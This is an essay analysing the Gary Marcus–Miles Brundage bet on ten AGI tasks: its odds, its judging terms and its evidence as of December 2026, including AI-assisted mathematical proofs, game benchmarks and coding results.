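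The 91% is also weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than it looks. Both men have pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. Suppose Brundage would have given the money away anyway, and thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does 90% as much good as a dollar to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $2,000, and winning gains him the equivalent of $200. The ratio is still ten to one, so the break-even probability is still 91%, but the penalty for overconfidence is a tenth as large as it seemed. Someone might accept that risk for the publicity alone, and the two men described the bet as a contribution to public discussion.

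Unlike Christiano and Yudkowsky, Marcus and Brundage published no probabilities, so observers can't calculate how much credit the winner should get.

When 54 people had forecast on Metaculus's question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. At those odds, a fair stake for Brundage against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. That question's later deadline explains some of the difference between the forecasts, but the bet's higher threshold and prize-caliber tasks probably explain more.

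### The judges and the feasibility clause

A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will decide the bet with "broad discretion." The judges can consult anyone, take months to decide, and rule on how general the successful systems are. Marcus and Brundage named no judges in the announcement and didn't specify what happens if they can't agree on any. Marcus's claim in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks is his opinion as a bettor, not a ruling by the panel.

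Under the feasibility clause, a task counts as done if AI could do it at modest cost by the end of 2027, even if nobody has tried. Marcus and Brundage suggested $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They did not want Brundage to lose a task merely because no company expected to profit from it. Yudkowsky had complained of a similar problem with the Grand Challenge's open-source rule.

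They also ruled out using ten completely separate systems. They allow some tailoring, since people also need to have seen films to write great screenplays, but its cost must be reasonable and the result can't be a bespoke system for a single task. These terms leave open how many systems, between one and ten, could be used. Marcus had been stricter with Musk, and clarified in June 2024 that a single system had to do all three required tasks.

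There is a good case for giving judges this much freedom. Polymarket's Olympiad market had fixed conditions, and they pointed to a No after an AI had scored gold. Films are harder to reduce to rules than exam scores. One reader told Marcus and Brundage about a holiday argument among people who disagreed over how far Baroness Schraeder, in *The Sound of Music*, is meant to come across as a Nazi sympathizer. Several of them had seen the film more than five times and still couldn't say. One of the bettors replied that a great answer would be "hard to say," with considerations on each side. A judge using an answer key with one correct response would have to mark that wrong. Another reader warned that companies racing to beat a test will game it if they can, which is harder when a panel can change the questions.

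But nobody outside the panel can know beforehand what will count, so a forecaster has to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology. The feasibility clause makes this harder, because the judges may have to decide how an attempt that nobody made would have gone. Trying all ten tasks at the suggested limits would take $10 million of computing and 100 person-weeks of work, or about two years for one person, to settle a bet involving $22,000. Marcus and Brundage did not arrange for anyone to pay for these attempts. For tasks that nobody has tried, the panel will probably have to rely on expert opinion.

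The phrase "per-task basis" is ambiguous too, because the million-dollar limit might apply to building the ability or to each use of it. That amount is modest for a Nobel-caliber discovery but absurd for one obituary. Ten person-weeks of effort is also hard to reconcile with "little or no human involvement" in the prize-caliber tasks, unless people do all their work before the AI starts writing.

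Discretion seems right for questions about a film's plot, where any fixed answer key would be crude. But it is a poor substitute for a number when the bettors could easily have set one, such as how many legal briefs an AI has to get right.

### Too hard, and hard to measure

Many readers thought the top tier was far beyond general intelligence. One told Marcus and Brundage that the prize-caliber tasks verged on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Another said they were beyond 99.99999% of humans. In 2026, the Physics Forums user gleem wrote in *On Progress Toward AGI* that most people would find even the four "ordinary adult" tasks harder than Marcus expects, and that nobody uses such tasks to measure human intelligence.

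Marcus and Brundage's wording partly answers this. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but did not claim that seven would show it hadn't. They also said that the tasks came from criteria both for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. But the same wording makes the bet lopsided as a test, because Marcus could win even if AI did everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do, and formal proofs as well. His victory would be weak evidence about whether AGI exists, much weaker than a victory for Brundage.

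"Caliber" is harder to defend. The novelist Rebecca Makkai, who chaired the 2026 Pulitzer fiction jury, explains in *Book Prizes Don't Work How You Think* (2026) that panels for prizes of this kind read many published, eligible books and usually narrow them to a shortlist and then a winner. The panel compares books with one another, so no fixed score makes a book Pulitzer-caliber.

A reader of the bet suggested a blind test in which judges would read unfamiliar books or screenplays and try to pick out the AI-written ones. AI would pass if the judges grouped one of its texts with the award-winning human works. This would at least produce a countable result, but if AI entered enough texts, one might pass by luck. Judges can also mistake a text for human work without thinking it deserves a prize, so asking them to rank the texts by quality would come closer to what the task requires.

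The same reader thought a specialized system such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, could arguably manage the Nobel-caliber task, since its developers had just won a Nobel Prize. The terms seem to exclude this example because people did much of the work and AlphaFold was built for one purpose.

Other objections concerned error rates. One reader pointed out that an AI can always get lucky once, for example by writing one brief without invented cases, which leaves the bet open to cherry-picking. The coding task requires AI to work "reliably" and the video-game task covers "almost any" new game, but the terms set no pass rate for either. A brief must contain no invented cases, but the terms don't specify how many briefs the AI must write.

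The coding task drew the most detailed criticism. In 2022 a reader had asked Marcus whether the AI had to write all 10,000 lines in one go, without testing and fixing them, which probably no living programmer could do. Marcus and Brundage reused the wording unchanged. After they announced the bet, another reader noted that an operating system kernel or a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, and that 10,000 lines of Prolog can express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of Cobol. This reader offered no remedy, because it is hard to specify the difficulty without specifying the program. Marcus and Brundage did tighten the third task, by requiring biographies and obituaries of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*.

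### Daniel Litt and the twenty papers

One objection led to a change in the tenth task, which originally covered "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature." A formal proof has to rest on definitions and theorems that have also been formalized, and people have formalized only part of mathematics. A ten-page proof may depend on earlier papers, which depend on others, so an AI might have to formalize hundreds of pages before it could start on the proof itself.

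The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of the challenge and discussed them with Davis, who had originally framed it. Marcus and Brundage then added a footnote to the word "arbitrary" that they said softened and clarified the task. The test now uses only proofs that quote theorems and definitions already in existing formal libraries, or proofs that can be traced back to those libraries by reading at most N additional pages in other papers. The AI must succeed on all 20 such papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics, and the judges still have the final say.

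The footnote makes the material easier but sets a severe pass mark, since the AI must succeed on all 20 papers. If it succeeds on each paper with probability r, independently of the others, it passes with probability r²⁰. An AI that succeeds on 90% of such papers would pass only 12% of the time, and one that succeeds on 95% would pass 36% of the time. An even chance of passing requires about 96.6%. A perfect score would not prove near-perfect reliability, since an AI that failed one paper in seven would get all 20 right about 5% of the time. Even so, this is the only one of the ten tasks with both a sample size and a pass mark.

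Marcus and Brundage left the value of N as "TBA," though it largely determines how hard the task is. An N of zero would limit the test to papers that build directly on the libraries, while an N of several hundred could extend it much further into modern research. They also gave no date for "existing" libraries. Because these libraries keep growing, more papers will qualify in 2027 than in 2024. They did not settle who picks the papers or how many attempts the AI gets.

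Published proofs sometimes contain mistakes, and a computer would reject a faithful translation of a wrong proof. Unless the judges make an exception, one such paper among the 20 could make an AI fail the task even if the AI made no errors. The reader who questioned the coding task in 2022 also asked what should happen if the prose fits more than one formal proof and the AI produces a valid one that the mathematician didn't intend. Under the footnote, the judges would decide that case as well.

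## How the ten tasks stood in December 2026

In September 2026, Marcus put the number of solved tasks at about zero. He also cited the list that month when Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived" after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Brundage does not appear to have said publicly how the bet stands, and the two do not appear to have named judges.

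Marcus made his count before AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November and settled the invariant subspace problem in December. He gave only a total, without going through the tasks one by one.

### Films, novels, biographies and games

An average score is a poor guide to whether an AI can do the first three tasks. An AI that answers 99% of questions about new films correctly would get 50 questions about one film all right only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent. Marcus and Brundage want film summaries with nothing made up and "reliable" answers about novels, so an AI could do well on a benchmark and still fail these tasks.

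But people also misremember films, so it would be odd to hold AI to a standard no viewer meets. In a fair test, an AI and a few dozen ordinary adults would watch a film on its opening day and answer the same questions, and graders would mark the answers without knowing who gave them. The AI would pass if it made no more mistakes than a typical viewer. The same design works for a novel on its publication day.

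When the bet was new, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. This supports Brundage's side, but it is a forecast for a later deadline, not a test result. Marcus's best argument is that machines still make things up when smart people usually don't. If he is right, several tasks are at risk, because the terms forbid invention in film summaries, biographies and legal briefs. But his complaint is too general to show how often the best system would go wrong on a particular new film.

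The biography task is a little less strict, since it rules out only "obvious" hallucinations. It is also the easiest of the three to check, because an editor could trace every sentence in a batch of obituaries to a reliable source and then ask readers to compare them with ones from the *New York Times*.

ARC-AGI-3, a test relevant to new video games, puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. The AGI Society reports that the testing group ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard setup and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between requests. The model also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

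The higher score seems to be the right one for the bet. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring at reasonable cost, and letting a model keep its own notes is a small adjustment that would help with any game. People would also play badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

Marcus could answer that ARC-AGI-3 consists of environments built for a test, while the task covers "almost any" new video game. He could also point to a harder test, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to measure whether AI improves with repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced it in July and reported that AI struggled to learn from experience. GPT-6 Astra came out after that, so the result may be out of date. To settle this, judges could take 20 commercial games released after the model was finished, give the model a few hours with each, and then set it puzzles that the games'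 makers never wrote. On present evidence, Brundage has a better claim to this task than to any other ordinary-adult task.

### Legal briefs and bug-free programs

Under the feasibility clause, the legal task depends on what AI could do at modest cost. The suggested budget would cover a step that looks up every citation in a database of cases and throws out any it can't find. Invented cases in court filings are poor evidence of what AI could do, because they mainly show that a lawyer didn't check the brief, and the lawyer may have used a free or old chatbot. A count of bad filings doesn't give an error rate either, since sound briefs written with AI attract no attention.

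Such a check would not catch a real case that the AI had misdescribed, but the terms only forbid "hallucinating any cases," so Brundage's position on citations looks strong. Marcus has more room to dispute whether the briefs would be "cogent" and "persuasive," which no database can check.

Judges would need a fairly large sample to be confident about the citations. If an AI wrote 300 briefs without inventing a case, they could be about 95% confident that it invents cases in fewer than 1% of briefs. To assess persuasiveness, experienced judges could compare the AI's briefs with those of the human lawyers in the same cases, without knowing which was which.

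The gap between ordinary use and the best possible performance matters for software too. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an attempt to have Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, replicate an interactive web interface for an economic model. The interface worked, but it had too many inaccuracies and missing parts to be usable. The researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would manage this on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. The researcher deliberately gave the AI much less help than was possible, to reflect everyday use. That makes sense for a question about one's job, but as a test for the bet it involves too little effort to help the AI and is perhaps too strict in requiring success on the first try.

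Marcus can make a better case from OpenAI's own figures. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through a computer's command line. A system that fails about two in five tasks is hard to call reliable, even if the tasks are difficult and most are probably unlike writing a 10,000-line program.

Brundage's best evidence is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to produce. It consists of about 17 million lines written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a language for proofs, and computers have checked all of it, so the code has no errors that matter. But Lean could check that code against an exact statement of the theorem. A person who asks for a payroll program in plain English gives the AI no such statement, and many bugs come from misunderstanding what the person wanted. The task also requires working from a plain-language description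 or with a non-expert user, and the mathematician behind the Riemann proof was highly expert.

A convincing test would have non-experts commission several dozen large programs, after which independent engineers would spend a fixed time trying to break them.

### Prize-caliber books and screenplays

In September, Marcus said that the smartest people can write Pulitzer-worthy novels and AI can't. The seventh task is harder than writing such a novel because it also requires nonfiction. An AI writing nonfiction with little human help would have to do its own research, and a book that relied on people to conduct its interviews might not qualify.

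The terms require reliability for novels and code but not for the prize-caliber tasks, a concession Brundage could use. An AI could write a thousand screenplays within the budget and submit the best one, and human involvement would stay low if the AI did the choosing. Marcus would presumably answer that choosing is the hard part. An AI that can't tell a great screenplay from a competent one gains little from writing a thousand, and if a person picks the winner, that person has supplied much of the judgment the task is meant to test.

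Instead of using a prize, judges could collect manuscripts by accomplished authors before publication, so that readers wouldn't recognize them, and mix in a small fixed number of AI-written ones. Two separate panels of former prize jurors would then rank all the manuscripts. The second panel matters because jurors disagree. One high placing for an AI book would mean little if the panels chose very different favorites among the human books. But if they largely agreed, and both put an AI book near the top, it would be hard to deny that the book is of prize caliber. Comparing short passages would take much less work, but it wouldn't show whether the AI can sustain a plot or an argument over hundreds of pages.

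### Two mathematical discoveries

The ninth task, a Nobel-caliber discovery, changed most during 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof also covers a broader version, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann stated the original hypothesis in 1859. It says where the zeros of a certain function lie, which gives the best possible bound on the error in estimating how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

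The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main shared library of mathematics.) They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check on all 175,187 files and found no errors, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

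In an account quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge gives a good deal of credit to both himself and Claude. He had a plan for combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right full-scale version. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His example involves an older argument by Stepanov that proves an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. The argument relies on multiplicity, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Constructions called theta lifts can each mimic multiplicity, and Claude suggested chaining √X of them together for a sum of length X.

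In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but said current AI could not have managed it alone. He stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude extensively and that the two had relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in a field like medicine. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that didn't generalize to much else.

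Marcus is right about human involvement in the Riemann proof. The task allows "little or no" help, and Alpöge supplied the strategy. AI can clearly make other discoveries with very little help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a contrast from Quanta Magazine between the months of expert-guided work on the Riemann proof and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

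The invariant subspace problem is a better fit. It concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved transformations, on an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles called a Hilbert space. The question was whether every such operator maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators that don't, but only on more general spaces. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released an example on a Hilbert space, so the answer is no.

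*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic credited the paper and its formal proof to an internal Claude model. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the work and improved the presentation. The formal proof has only 3,753 lines, and Go Check Yourself rebuilt it and ran it through three separate checkers. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a walkthrough for human readers. It should not matter that the model is internal, because the bet depends on whether such AI systems exist and does not require their release.

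Here people seem to have contributed little to the discovery itself. It is much less clear that the result is paradigm-shifting. It settles a famous question and contradicts two 2023 preprints, but mathematicians already knew that such operators existed on other spaces. A counterexample can change a field if its construction proves useful elsewhere, but nobody could know within days of the release whether this one would.

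The Riemann proof has a stronger claim to be paradigm-shifting, though people dispute that too. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested it might be the "Move 37" of mathematics, a reference to a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, said people had named proving the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI more often than any other result. Forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035.

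These are reasons to think that AI has changed mathematics, but the task asks for a discovery whose content changes a field, and few people understood the content of this one. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, though the Lean code does. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight. That seems too strong a requirement for a proof, but it is a reasonable one for a paradigm shift.

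Time may help Brundage here, because the judges won't rule until 2028 or so, and other mathematicians may be using the proof's method by then. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects distilling the ideas to take years, but Rubinstein was already checking a shortened version of the proof on 25 November.

Marcus could also object that mathematics isn't science. It has no Nobel Prize, and in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, Neuroskeptic (2026), writing as a neuroscientist, separates the "empirical world of evidence, experiments, and data" from the realm of proofs. This is a fair reading of "scientific," but the objection is weak because "Nobel-caliber" describes how important a discovery is. A judge who rejected a proof of the most famous problem in mathematics because it was mathematics would seem to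 be deciding the bet on a technicality.

A candidate from physics avoids this problem. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to carry out a calculation in his old subfield of theoretical physics, which Claude did within about a month. The feat is impressive, but it is a poor example of a new paradigm because he deliberately chose a calculation that researchers knew how to do in principle and that was out of reach because of the amount of computation it required.

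So the Riemann proof probably fails because humans were too involved, and the invariant subspace result may fail because it isn't important enough. A single discovery that met both requirements would settle the task in Brundage's favor. The clearest example would be a finding in biology or physics that came from a brief request, was confirmed by experiments, and was then built on by other researchers.

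### Turning published proofs into formal ones

The Riemann proof is also the best evidence on the tenth task. Marcus gives Mathlib's size as over two million lines, so Alpöge and Claude's code is roughly eight times as large. Their code depends directly only on Mathlib, so they had to formalize everything else the argument took from the literature. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. By comparison, formalizing a single paper whose sources are close to what existing libraries cover looks manageable. AI has also formalized work in other areas, including the invariant subspace result and OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

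Daniel Litt, whose concerns led to the amended test of 20 papers, has also become less skeptical. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that by August 2026 he had conceded a separate bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

Marcus's best reply is that all these systems formalized AI-assisted proofs, which the AI could rearrange whenever a step was awkward. The test uses other people's published proofs. As De Toffoli and Duede point out, published proofs are often incomplete, full of unstated assumptions, and sometimes slightly wrong.

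Passing all 20 is also a demanding standard. McBurnett downloaded the formal proofs from OpenAI's October release and found them internally consistent. However, Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem their paper claimed. A computer will accept a valid proof even if it proves the wrong statement. If an AI got each paper right at the same rate, about 87%, and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right only about 6% of the time.

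That probably understates what AI could do with serious effort, since OpenAI was publishing in bulk and a second system could compare each formal statement with its paper before submission. But it shows why one very large success doesn't guarantee 20 ordinary ones.

This should be the easiest task to settle. Once Marcus and Brundage fill the gaps in its terms, experts need only confirm that each formal statement matches the original, which they could do before the deadline.

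### The count so far

"Open" in this table means that none of the evidence above measures performance on the task itself, so the task counts as neither met nor unmet.

| Task | Standing | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Films | Open | Errors compared with ordinary viewers of a new film |
| 2. Novels | Open | Reliability on a newly published book |
| 3. Biographies and obituaries | Open | Tracing each claim to a source, and quality of writing |
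| 4. New video games | Disputed, leaning met | Whether ARC-AGI-3 results carry over to commercial games |
| 5. Legal briefs | Open | Persuasiveness, more than invented cases |
| 6. Bug-free code | Disputed | Reliability when there is no formal statement to check against |
| 7. Pulitzer-caliber books | Open | Blind ranking of whole books, fiction and nonfiction |
| 8. Oscar-caliber screenplays | Open | Blind ranking, with AI choosing its own entry |
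| 9. Nobel-caliber discoveries | Disputed | One result that is both important and largely AI's own |
| 10. Formal proofs | Disputed, leaning met | A perfect score on 20 papers by other people |

Of the top four tasks, discoveries and formal proofs are most likely to decide the bet. AI has already produced results close to what both require, and judging them depends less on taste than judging a novel or a screenplay. If AI passes both, along with all six easier tasks, Brundage can win without a prize-caliber book or screenplay.
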